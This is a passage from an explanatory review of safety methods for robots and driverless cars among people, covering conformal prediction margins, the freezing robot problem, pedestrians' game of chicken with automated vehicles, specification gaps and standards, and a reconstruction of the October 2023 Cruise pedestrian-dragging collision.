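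Fisac and colleagues tested the method with 48 recorded walks by 16 people. They replayed each walk while a simulated drone crossed the room, and compared a drone that inferred β with two that kept it fixed, one at 10 and the other at 0.05. When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew about, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the drone's map, the drone that inferred β generally stayed further from them than the other two and reached its goal sooner. When people headed for a goal the drone did not know about, the three kept similar distances, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster.

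These results support the idea, since the robot became more cautious when its model was wrong but was no slower overall. However, the recorded people could not react to the drone, and the method assumes that people don't. The 1% limit is also weaker than it appears because the planner, to save computing time, uses the highest collision risk at any single moment as the risk for the whole path. If ten moments each carried an independent risk of 0.9%, the path would pass the check with a total risk of about 8.6%. The real total is probably lower, because the risks at neighbouring moments overlap and the drone keeps replanning, but Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic.

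In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) used this kind of prediction on a real robot moving at up to 1.1 metres per second in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people. They simulated 8,192 possible futures for each person in parallel on a graphics processor. In a timing test, a prediction for one person took about 8 milliseconds, 300 times faster than a basic version on an ordinary processor.

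With several people in the room, the predicted movements filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues solved this by excluding fast movement from the predictions for anyone the camera detected as standing still. Like the pavement assumption in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, this fails when somebody sets off suddenly. The researchers also observed an unreported number of near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real behaviour.

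### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction does not require a model of what people want. It turns a predictor's past errors into a safety margin, whatever the predictor is and whatever shape its errors have. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to motion planning in these steps:

1. Train a predictor on one set of recorded movements.
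2. Run it on n further recordings, the calibration cases, and measure how far each prediction was from the person's true position.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and add an infinite error at the end of the list.
4. Calculate (n + 1)(1 − δ), round it up to a whole number, and use the error at that place in the list as the margin.
5. Plan a path that stays at least that far from each predicted position, in addition to the normal clearance.

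If a new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all n + 1 errors, so the chance that it is no larger than the chosen error is at least 1 − δ.

Suppose a designer has 99 calibration cases. For a δ of 0.05, the margin is the 95th smallest error, which might be 0.8 metres. For a δ of 0.01, it is the 99th, the largest error recorded, which might be 2.1 metres. For a δ of 0.005, the formula gives 99.5, which rounds up to 100, and the 100th error is the infinite one. With n calibration cases, the margin is infinite for any δ below 1/(n + 1), so a δ of 10⁻⁸ would take about 100 million cases, consistent with the trend that Cheng and colleagues found. A fitted Gaussian gives a finite radius for any δ, however little data it was fitted to. An infinite margin is useless for driving, but it makes the shortage of data obvious.

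A guarantee for a whole journey needs more data still, because the designer has to divide δ among the time steps. Lindemann and colleagues simulated a car at a junction with four pedestrians. They had 1,500 calibration cases and divided a δ of 0.05 among 30 half-second steps, which left 1/600 for each step. By the formula, the margin at each step was the second-largest of the 1,500 errors. In one of 100 test runs, the car came closer to a pedestrian than the set distance. The target allowed up to 5%, and one violation in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%.

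In a separate simulation with three pedestrians, all three stayed within the margins throughout 498 of 500 tests (99.6%), compared with a target of 95%. The margins were probably wider than necessary, because dividing δ among the steps allows for errors at different steps always occurring in different tests, but in practice one unusual walk often causes errors at several steps.

The car experiment did not exactly match the conditions of the proof. Each run lasted 60 steps, twice as many as the margins allowed for. The proof also assumes that the planner can find an acceptable path at every step, but the researchers had to let it break the margins, with a penalty, so that it could always return a path. Having only one violation is therefore encouraging evidence about the method in practice, but it does not confirm the theorem.

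### People whom the calibration cases do not represent

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, point out that it no longer holds when traffic density, visibility or social norms change. A margin calibrated on recordings of a quiet junction at midday has no guaranteed coverage at the same junction when school lets out. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) finds that using the margins changes how others interact with the robot, so the robot's own behaviour can also make the calibration cases out of date.

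Suitable cases are slow to collect. Successive moments in one drive are closely related, so 1,000 of them do not count as 1,000 separate cases. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) uses recorded drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and takes only one case from each driving session. Its coverage targets are 90% and 95%. At one case per session, a δ of 0.001 would need at least 999 sessions.

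Coverage can also be good on average but poor for a particular group. Suppose 5% of the pedestrians at a junction are children. If the margins contain 97.4% of the adults' movements but only half of the children's, overall coverage is still 95%. A designer could calculate a separate margin for children, but the car would have to recognise them reliably, and the n in the 1/(n + 1) limit would then be the number of children in the data. The same problem arises with cyclists when most of the recordings show people on foot.

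### Adjusting the margin on the move

Adaptive conformal prediction changes the margin as new errors come in. Gibbs and Candès proposed it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), and Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, applied it to robots. The robot picks its margin from its recent errors using a working threshold, δ(t), and updates this threshold after each step:

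δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ(δ − error(t)).

Here error(t) is 1 if somebody moved outside the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of each adjustment. With δ at 0.05 and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers the working threshold by 0.0095, which widens the margin. A step without a miss raises it by 0.0005. Nineteen such steps cancel one miss, so the working threshold stays level only if about one step in 20 is a miss.

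Dixit and colleagues prove that, over T steps, the average probability of staying inside the margin is at least

1 − δ − (δ(0) + γ)/(Tγ).

If the working threshold starts at 0.05, the guaranteed average is 89% over 100 steps and 94.4% over 1,000. This guarantee holds even when people's behaviour changes along the way, which is an advantage over the ordinary method. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as a weaker guarantee because it is only an average.

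High average coverage may do little to protect the next person a robot meets. Suppose the robot makes two predictions a second, and somebody crosses its path once every 100 predictions. Each time, the first five predictions miss and the other 95 are correct. The robot is wrong for the 2.5 seconds that matter most, yet its average coverage is exactly 95%.

The correction then lasts longer than it needs to. Five misses in a row reduce the working threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025. If the robot chooses its margin from its last 99 errors, any threshold below 0.01 makes the margin infinite. It stays infinite for the next 15 steps, or 7.5 seconds, by which time the person may have gone. Dixit and colleagues avoid infinite margins by using the furthest that the obstacle could physically move, so the robot in effect switches to a worst-case prediction after a run of misses.

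Longer forecasts add a further delay, because the robot cannot check a four-second forecast until four seconds have passed. The proof covers only predictions one step ahead.

Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone dodging a frisbee. The planner found a workable path only 81% to 84% of the time, compared with 97% to 98% for a method that assumed Gaussian errors. When it found one, the drone avoided the frisbee in at least 99.2% of runs. The researchers blame the failures on sudden jumps in the size of the margin, which happen when γ is too large. A smaller γ would make the jumps smaller, but the drone would take longer to respond to a real change in behaviour.

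### Tests in crowds

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the most detailed results with simulated pedestrians. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a robot to cross a 12-metre square with 20 people in it. The robot received adaptive margins as part of its input, and training limited how far it intruded into them. The researchers compared it with a robot that had the same kind of network but neither the margins nor the limit. They ran 1,250 tests in each crowd and averaged the results over three trained policies.

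| Simulated crowd | Collisions without the method | Collisions with it | Trip time without the method | Trip time with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 7.3% | 2.9% | 12.9 s | 17.5 s |
| One person in five may rush | 25.8% | 12.8% | 13.3 s | 18.3 s |
| People walk in groups | 28.9% | 5.7% | 14.9 s | 20.2 s |
| People follow a different walking rule | 4.3% | 1.0% | 12.4 s | 18.2 s |

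The method at least halved the collision rate in every crowd and added about five seconds to each trip. The margins alone, without the cost limit, reduced the collision rate in the familiar crowd only to 5.9%.

The collision rates are still far too high for a robot among real people. Even in the familiar crowd, the robot hit somebody in about one in 34 crossings. When a fifth of the people could move at up to 2 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed, it hit somebody in one in eight. Adaptive margins reduced the harm from this change in behaviour but did not remove it. Yao and colleagues ran the policy on a real robot outdoors and report safe behaviour in sparse and dense crowds.

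*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) measures coverage directly, with a target of 90%. It reports that coverage can temporarily fall below the target in unfamiliar crowds, when prediction errors change substantially. The usual guarantee also no longer applies once the robot trims its margins to keep moving.

Without trimming, the margins may stop the robot from getting anywhere. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner with adaptive conformal margins in simulated crowds of 4 to 12 people. When the robot had to walk against a stream of eight people, that planner took an average of 102 seconds per trip and never reached the goal within the time limit. The paper's own method took 39 seconds and succeeded in 90% of trials. In a separate test in which behaviour shifted, the adaptive margins repeatedly became infinite. This is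 another case of the freezing robot problem, although the robot in these tests made long detours as well as stopping.

CoCoNav first plans a path with a penalty, but not a ban, on entering the margins, then checks whether the path stays outside them. If it doesn't, the robot tries fallbacks such as slowing down or turning while braking, and if those fail too, it brakes to a stop. Across three patterns of crowd movement and three densities, it reached the goal in at least 80% of trials and collided in at most 10%, but each setting had only ten trials. For one setting, a later comparison in the same paper lists a collision rate of 20% rather than the 10% in the main results. One extra collision in ten trials would explain the difference.

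Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on the share of time steps in which the robot comes too close to somebody. Over the long run, that share is at most δ plus the share of steps in which the robot failed to track a nearby person or had no action that passed the check. If δ is 0.05 and no action passes in 8% of steps, the limit is 13%, even with perfect tracking. An operator can count the steps with no approved action, which is better than assuming that a safe fallback always exists. But those steps are likely to come when people are closest, and braking may not be enough because somebody can still walk into a stopped robot.

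## How people change their behaviour around the machine

People usually make way for a robot, as they would for another pedestrian. A robot that does not account for this may find no safe path through a crowd that would have let it pass, but relying on it risks a collision whenever somebody does not move. People may also learn that a machine always gives way, and stop making way for it.

### The freezing robot problem

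In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied why robots freeze in crowds. Once a scene is complex enough, the planner classes every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. They concluded that the quality of individual predictions, and the uncertainty in them, had little to do with the problem, even though uncertain predictions can fill all the free space.

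Suppose a robot 50 centimetres wide meets four people walking abreast down a 3-metre corridor. Each person is also 50 centimetres wide, which leaves five gaps of 20 centimetres, counting those beside the walls. Even if the robot predicted perfectly where each person would walk in its absence, it would find no way through. With the robot there, the two people in the middle might each move 20 centimetres aside and the outer two 10 centimetres, which would open a gap of 60 centimetres. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) explain in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* that a planner that does not anticipate this cooperation will choose a highly evasive path, however accurately it predicts each person's movements separately.

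Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, built a planner that predicts everybody's path together, including the robot's. It starts with a separate probability distribution for each path. For every pair of paths, at every moment, it then multiplies the probability by

1 − α exp(−D/(2h²)),

where D is the distance between the two, h sets the size of the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two people would be in the same place and close to 1 when they are far apart. Combinations of paths that include a collision therefore become very improbable. In the corridor, the most probable combination would be one in which everyone shifts a little and the robot goes through the middle. The robot follows its own path in that combination and recalculates at the next observation.

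The researchers tested the planner in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to cross 6 metres of floor. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

| Planner | Runs | Runs the operator had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed individual predictions, no cooperation | 126 | 63% |
| Simpler individual predictions, with cooperation | 89 | 28% |
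| Detailed individual predictions, with cooperation | 108 | 19% |

The planner that modelled cooperation but made simpler predictions did much better than the one that made detailed predictions without modelling cooperation, which is good evidence for the 2010 claim. Without a cooperation model, the robot tended to creep along the walls, where its steering was not precise enough. A more cautious planner, which only drove straight ahead when the way was clear, never needed an emergency stop but could not get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

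The operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably influenced the crowd. People in dense crowds had barely noticed an earlier, slimmer version of the robot, so the researchers made it bulkier and gave it a sun hat. The results therefore apply to a robot that people can easily see.

Robots perform worse in crowds well before they freeze. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, cite a threefold drop in performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, whereas literal freezing began only at 0.55. They attribute the drop to robots misjudging how willing people are to make room. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian reach opposite sides of a doorway wide enough for both. If the robot predicts the person's path before planning its own, it dodges out of the way. If it models cooperation but assumes the person will be as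 flexible at the door as in open space, it expects the person to slow down and then dart through, and plans a similarly aggressive path. The two pass through together only when the planner lets both parties' flexibility change as they approach. The example is constructed and has one pedestrian, so it illustrates the argument but does not test it.

### Relying on people to make way

A cooperation model lets the robot move by assuming that people will make room for it. If one of the two people in the middle of the corridor is looking at a phone and does not move, the 40-centimetre gap is too narrow for the robot. Because the planner follows the most probable combination of paths, a one-in-100 chance that somebody will not move may have no effect on its plan. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the prediction is correct, and that this is "presumably" untrue.

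The cafeteria robot could make such mistakes without serious consequences because its top speed was 0.3 metres per second and it could stop in half a second. A merging car that relies on the driver behind to slow down has much less time to correct its plan.

Cooperation also burdens the people who provide it. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reviews studies of robots in public places and notes that bystanders repeatedly had to clear space for robots whose developers portrayed them as fully autonomous.

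Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, tried to reduce freezing without this assumption. Their robot predicts where the people likely to block it will be, draws a boundary around those positions, and turns away before reaching it. They report over 80% less freezing than with earlier methods in challenging scenes, but accept that beyond a certain density, freezing is hard to eliminate unless people cooperate.

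### The pedestrian game

A car that always stops for people gives them less reason to make way. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analysed this as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The table applies the game to a pedestrian who wants to cross in front of a car. Its illustrative numbers express every outcome as seconds lost, first for the pedestrian and then for the car passenger.

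| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | 0, 5 | 1,000,000, 100,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 10, 5 | 10, 0 |

An encounter between a pedestrian and a car has two stable outcomes, in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian steps out and the car stops, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. Which one happens depends on what the pedestrian expects the car to do.

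Suppose being hit is as bad for a pedestrian as losing 1,000,000 seconds, and waiting takes 10 seconds. If the car fails to stop with probability p, stepping out means an average loss of 1,000,000p seconds, so it is the better choice whenever p is below one in 100,000. If one human driver in 1,000 is too drunk or distracted to stop, the average loss is 1,000 seconds, so the pedestrian waits. If the car is certain to stop, the pedestrian loses nothing by stepping out and should do so every time. Each person who does so delays the car by five seconds.

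UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball's comparison to driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". City planners could respond with fences and stricter jaywalking enforcement, or give more streets over to pedestrians. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball presents the second option as a possible benefit of driverless cars.

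The argument holds only if pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless and those cars have room to brake. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes that in mixed traffic, pedestrians may wait because they can't tell. People who have learned that driverless cars stop may pay less attention to how much room the cars need to brake, and the cars' caution would then itself create some dangerous situations.

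In theory, a car could restore the old balance by occasionally refusing to stop. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) develops a version of the game in which the two sides make a series of decisions as they approach each other. Under each side's best strategy, the chance of not yielding may become very small but never reaches zero, because then the threat would not be credible. In the example above, a refusal rate of one in 100,000 would be just enough to make waiting as good as stepping out. But if people still stepped out in front of a fleet 60,000 times a day, the fleet would deliberately hit somebody about every 1.7 days, a policy no operator could defend.

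Real people may not play this way, either. Kalantari, Yang and Lee (2023) report that interactions between drivers and pedestrians at unsignalized crossings are not in line with the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution used in such games. The model is a reasonable guide to whether a guaranteed stop makes people more or less likely to step out, but not to how many will.

### People who test driverless cars

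Some people obstruct machines on purpose. In September 2026, Carscoops' *PSA* described a video of a man who hid behind a pole and jumped into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a driverless taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped, and he kept trying to get a reaction from it. A Jeep was stuck behind the Cybercab until the Jeep's driver changed lanes, so the man also put uninvolved people at risk. In the cafeteria trial, a visitor noticed that the robot was turning on the spot to find a clear path, and moved around with it to stay in front.

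These incidents show that a predictor has to allow for people who want to get in the way, but they don't show how often people do this. Finding out would require counting how often people step out in front of driverless cars and comparing that with human-driven cars on the same streets.

*Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian questionnaire in which 493 participants reported a significantly higher intention to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones in risky situations. They also thought crossing in front of automated vehicles was less risky. This agrees with Millard-Ball's prediction, but people may not do on a real road what they say they would do in a questionnaire.

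*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) measured how people behaved in front of a real vehicle that did not always yield. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed the path of a small self-driving car 20 times. For safety, the car's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to take small steps to slow down by a similar proportion. When the car and a volunteer were about to collide, the car chose between full speed and half speed every half second, with probabilities taken from the game of chicken.

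The volunteers rarely gave way when they were 4 metres from the crossing point, but if the car kept coming, almost all had given way by the time they reached it. The game model fitted this pattern closely. However, the best fit implied that the volunteers would accept a delay of only 3 seconds to avoid a collision, whereas people facing real traffic would presumably accept a far longer one. Soni and Fox suggest that the volunteers were partly avoiding an uncomfortably close pass. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat a car that could injure them.

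Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts, but the procedure pushed this figure towards an even split because the experimenter moved the car's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss. The study also did not compare this car with one that always yields, so it cannot show whether sometimes not yielding discourages people from pushing in.

The passenger had to make three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. All the volunteers involved said that they had been deliberately testing the passenger's reactions and would have been less aggressive without this protection. People may also behave somewhat more aggressively around a test car with a safety driver on board, at least where they can see the driver.

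### When a new policy makes old data invalid

An operator calculates a car's margin from calibration cases collected while the car followed one policy. The margin's guarantee holds only for the distribution of people's movements around the car under that policy. Once the operator uses the margin to plan a new policy, people's movements come from a different distribution, and the guarantee no longer applies. Collecting new data under the new policy gives a new margin, which changes the policy again.

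Suppose a car starts by adding a 2-metre margin to its normal clearance from every pedestrian's predicted path. At this margin, 90% of pedestrians stay within 0.8 metres of the prediction. People deviate more when the car passes closer, so with a margin of r metres, 90% of them stay within 1.4 − 0.3r metres. The operator does not know this formula and can only measure how far people deviate at the margin in use.

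In the first step, the operator adopts the 0.8-metre figure as the margin. The car now passes closer, and people react more strongly. The margin would have to be 1.16 metres to contain 90% of them, so the guarantee fails as soon as the new policy starts. In the second step, the operator measures 1.16 metres and adopts that. The new margin is wide enough, but pedestrians have already spent the whole first step near a car with an invalid guarantee.

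Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add an allowance for the reaction before the policy changes. They assume a limit, κ, on how many metres people's deviations can grow for each metre that the margin changes. If the current margin is r₀ and the measured error is q₀, the next margin, r₁, must satisfy

r₁ ≥ q₀ + κ|r₁ − r₀|.

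When the margin is shrinking, the smallest value that meets this condition is

r₁ = (q₀ + κr₀)/(1 + κ).

With κ set at 0.5, the first new margin in the example is (0.8 + 0.5 × 2)/1.5, or 1.2 metres. The table compares the two approaches.

| Step | Margin copied from the last measurement | Margin needed | Margin with the allowance | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 m | 0.80 m | 2.00 m | 0.80 m |
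| 1 | 0.80 m | 1.16 m | 1.20 m | 1.04 m |
| 2 | 1.16 m | 1.05 m | 1.09 m | 1.07 m |

With the allowance, the margin shrinks more slowly but is wide enough at every step. In effect, the method limits how far the policy can move before the operator collects new data.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested it on a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from the car, with 1,000 runs after each update and a coverage target of 90%. With the allowance, the margins shrank to about 0.78 metres and coverage held. When they recalibrated without the allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered later. These failures were less dangerous than they sound, because a pedestrian who leaves the predicted region by moving away from the car is not about to be hit. In a second simulation, with a drone flying among five others, every method, even those without an allowance, avoided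 all collisions. The other drones had also learned to avoid collisions, so they reacted little to the change in policy.

The guarantee depends heavily on κ. If people in the worked example were more sensitive, with deviations growing by 0.7 metres for each metre of margin removed, the first step would need a margin of 1.36 metres, and the 1.2-metre margin would be too small. The method also assumes that people respond gradually. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may instead switch abruptly, as in the pedestrian game, where a tiny change in p makes the pedestrian step out instead of waiting. No moderate value of κ accounts for such a switch. People may also learn about a fleet over several months, so the same policy could produce different behaviour in its second year.

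The operator must also start with a margin known to be safe, and each new policy has to run among people before anyone can recalibrate it. The proof that the margins eventually settle requires κ to be below one third. The drone simulation used 0.6, so the proof does not cover it, although its margins did settle.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, avoid real-world trials by simulating people's reactions. The robot makes a plan, simulates a crowd reacting to it, calibrates its safety margins on the simulated movements and plans again. It can repeat this cycle several times before it moves.

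In simulated crowds of ten people, the margins set by the main version of the method contained 93% of people's movements, compared with 85% for margins calibrated on crowds without a robot. But the new margins did not reduce collisions. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 of 100 tests, compared with 99 for the older margins. The robot also had an advantage that no robot has among real people, because the same walking model controlled both the test crowd and the people in its internal simulation.

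The proof is also weak at the settings used. It assumes that the repeated planning settles on one plan. Its upper limit on the probability of failure is the threshold for one person at one time step, multiplied by the number of people and the number of steps. With a threshold of 0.05, ten people and five steps, the limit is 2.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A limit of 5% would need a threshold of 0.001.

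### Making cars more assertive

An operator whose cars wait too long can make them more assertive, for example by letting them accept smaller gaps or edge into a junction sooner. The cafeteria trial is some evidence that this can help. At most densities, the robot with the full cooperation model crossed almost as quickly as one that a person drove by remote control, while the cautious planner's times rose steeply as the room filled up. But a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second can be assertive with little risk, so the result does not show that a car could do the same.

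Assertive driving can also conflict with a shield. Soni and Fox had to remove pedestrians from the input to their car's ordinary obstacle-avoidance software, which would otherwise have interfered with the game. This left the passenger's stop switch as the protection against hitting somebody. On a public road, a car could push forward like this only under a shield with looser assumptions.

Evidence that assertive settings lead to rule-breaking is harder to find. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a San Francisco video in which a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were slowing or holding back traffic, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. An overly assertive policy could cause such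 incidents, but so could a failure to recognise what the police cars were doing, or a cyclist who appeared too late. To separate these causes, an operator would have to publish how often its cars broke rules before and after a known change in their settings.

The benefits of such a change are also much easier to measure than the harm. Suppose a fleet makes 60,000 merges a day, and a more assertive setting saves five seconds on each. The operator can see a saving of 83 hours on the first day. If the same setting doubles the collision rate from one in 10 million merges to one in 5 million, expected collisions rise from about two to about four a year, too small a difference to detect within a year. By the time the operator had recorded enough collisions to detect the increase, other drivers might have become used to the assertive cars and begun to treat them differently.

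## Specifying safe behaviour on open roads

A reward, a cost limit and a shield all require someone to define unsafe behaviour before the car drives. Engineers usually begin with collisions and traffic rules, but these are not a complete definition. A car can avoid every collision and still block a fire engine, and a car that obeys every rule may wait for hours behind a parked lorry.

### The parked lorry and the fire engine

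If a lorry is unloading in a narrow street with a solid line down the middle, most drivers would check that the road was clear and cross the line to get past, and many traffic codes allow this. The same drivers would not cross the line to pass a queue at a red light, so an engineer has to specify how the two cases differ.

The merging reward of Bouton and colleagues has no term for painted lines. A car that learned from a similar reward, with plus 1 for reaching the end of the street and minus 1 for a collision, would cross a line whenever this saved time without causing a crash. With a penalty of 0.2 for crossing, the car earns 0.8 if it crosses at once, and the reward for waiting shrinks by 5% every half second. It therefore crosses whenever it expects to wait more than about 2 seconds, which includes most red lights. A penalty of 0.99 raises the threshold to about 45 seconds, and with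 a penalty of 1 or more the car never crosses. No single penalty can make the car treat the lorry and the queue differently, because the wait may be equally long in both cases, so the car needs to know why the vehicle ahead has stopped.

A cost limit has a similar loophole. If lorries block the lane on 2% of trips, the engineer might allow an average of 0.02 crossings per trip. The policy could meet this limit by waiting behind every lorry and using all its permitted crossings to overtake queues on blind bends.

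A shield that forbids crossing the line leaves the car stuck behind the lorry, which is another case of the freezing robot problem. If the shield let the car cross the line to pass any vehicle that had been stationary for 30 seconds, the car could get past the lorry, but it could also pull out around a queue at a level crossing.

The fire engine example shows a different omission. Suppose a car stops in its lane because it cannot interpret the scene ahead, and a fire engine comes up behind it. The car has hit nothing, so it receives the same reward as for ordinary waiting, and a cost that counts only collisions stays at zero. A shield makes this worse, because its fallback is to stop, which the designer has approved in advance.

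Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, cite at least 55 reports of robotaxis interfering with emergency responders in San Francisco, a figure that later rose to 74. Nobody definitively linked any of them to an injury, but the incidents delayed and distracted crews. Koopman and Widen suggest requiring a car to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software estimates.

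This rule is sensible, but each new rule can conflict with an older one. In the Cruise and Waymo cases described below, cars moved to get out of the way when they should have stayed still.

### What the engineering standards cover

The main safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with harm from malfunctions, so it does not cover a car that stops in front of a fire engine while working as designed. A newer standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers harm from functional insufficiencies. Koopman and Widen explain that these include gaps in the specification as well as technical limits, such as a sensor's inability to detect something behind a bus. A triggering condition is the circumstance in which an insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour. For the car that is allowed to overtake anything stationary for 30 seconds, the triggering condition is a long queue.

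Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has yet identified. Once they find one, they can change the design or restrict where the car operates. They continue until the remaining risk is no longer "unreasonable". The standard allows for improvements after release, but assumes the risk is already acceptable when the car first goes into service.

Koopman and Widen doubt that this is always possible, because there may be very many kinds of hazard, each very rare. Suppose there are 10 kinds and a car meets each one every 100,000 miles on average, so it meets some hazard every 10,000 miles. A test of 10 million miles would almost certainly reveal all 10. Now suppose there are 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The car still meets a hazard every 10,000 miles, but the same test would reveal only about 950 of the kinds. If engineers fixed all of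 those, the car would still meet a hazard about every 11,000 miles.

In the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), Simon Burton of the engineering company Bosch recommends starting with a restricted set of scenarios that engineers can handle with high confidence, and adding more as evidence accumulates. He suggests combining lists of scenarios with general rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and accepts that no one will ever fully understand the road.

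The restrictions form the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. An operator can exclude snow, motorways or a particular district. An exclusion is useful only if the car can tell when it is leaving the domain and respond safely. Even physical conditions can be difficult for the car to handle. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow down but not stop on faster roads when they detected a flooded lane they might be unable to drive through. But an operator can at least keep its cars away from roads that tend to flood.

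Unexpected human behaviour is much harder to exclude. An operator can avoid the streets around a school when lessons end, but somebody can step into the road or run a red light almost anywhere. A condition such as "nobody steps out suddenly" would be useless, because the car could detect that it had left its domain only once the person was in front of it. Such encounters would be rarer if the car kept to motorways, but people sometimes walk along motorways after a breakdown. Burton also warns that too many restrictions can create new ways to fail, since the car has to monitor each one and may hand control to a human driver more often.

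### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs what happened next, drawing on the legal and engineering investigations that Cruise commissioned.

After the light turned green, a pedestrian started to cross the far side of the junction against her signal. The Cruise car predicted that she would leave its lane in time and accelerated from about 9 to 22 kilometres an hour while she was still in it. She stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 35 kilometres an hour without braking, and its driver later fled.

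The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her roughly 6 metres. It stopped again because it had detected a spinning wheel, but it never recognised that a person was trapped. If it hadn't detected the spinning wheel, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

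The engineering investigation found no hardware or software fault. Koopman attributes the outcome to functional insufficiencies, and his timeline lets readers separate gaps in the specification from perception failures.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What the car did | Main kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 to −5.3 | Accelerated while she was in its lane | Specification |
| −4.8 | Predicted that her path and the Nissan's could meet, but did not consider a collision between them | Specification |
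| −2.0 onwards | Lost track of her, then recognised her only intermittently | Perception |
| −0.78 | Did not brake when she entered its lane | Perception |
| 0 | Classified the impact as a side collision | Perception |
| 1.8 | Moved off without establishing where she was | Both |
| 1.8 to 8.8 | Briefly detected her legs, but did not classify or track them | Perception |

In the first two steps, the car had the information it needed. Its design apparently did not require it to slow down for somebody it predicted would move away, or to prepare for a collision between two other road users. Braking 0.78 seconds before impact would still have avoided her completely. The stopping-distance formula gives a similar result. After a 0.2-second delay, a car at that speed braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 5.9 metres to stop, including the distance it travels during the delay.

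The pull-over is harder to classify. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), whether the car pulled over or stayed put depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car pulled over because it had misidentified the impact as coming from the side. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

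But the specification allowed these errors to set the car moving again. The car had braked because something in the road ahead might be a vulnerable road user, and after the impact it moved without anyone ruling that out. Requiring a remote worker's approval before it moved again would have prevented the dragging despite the perception errors. Remote staff connected within five seconds and could see that the car had hit somebody, but by then it was already moving. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged the decision to make cars pull over so quickly. He has no direct evidence of this, but the decision would be a natural response to complaints like those from the fire department.

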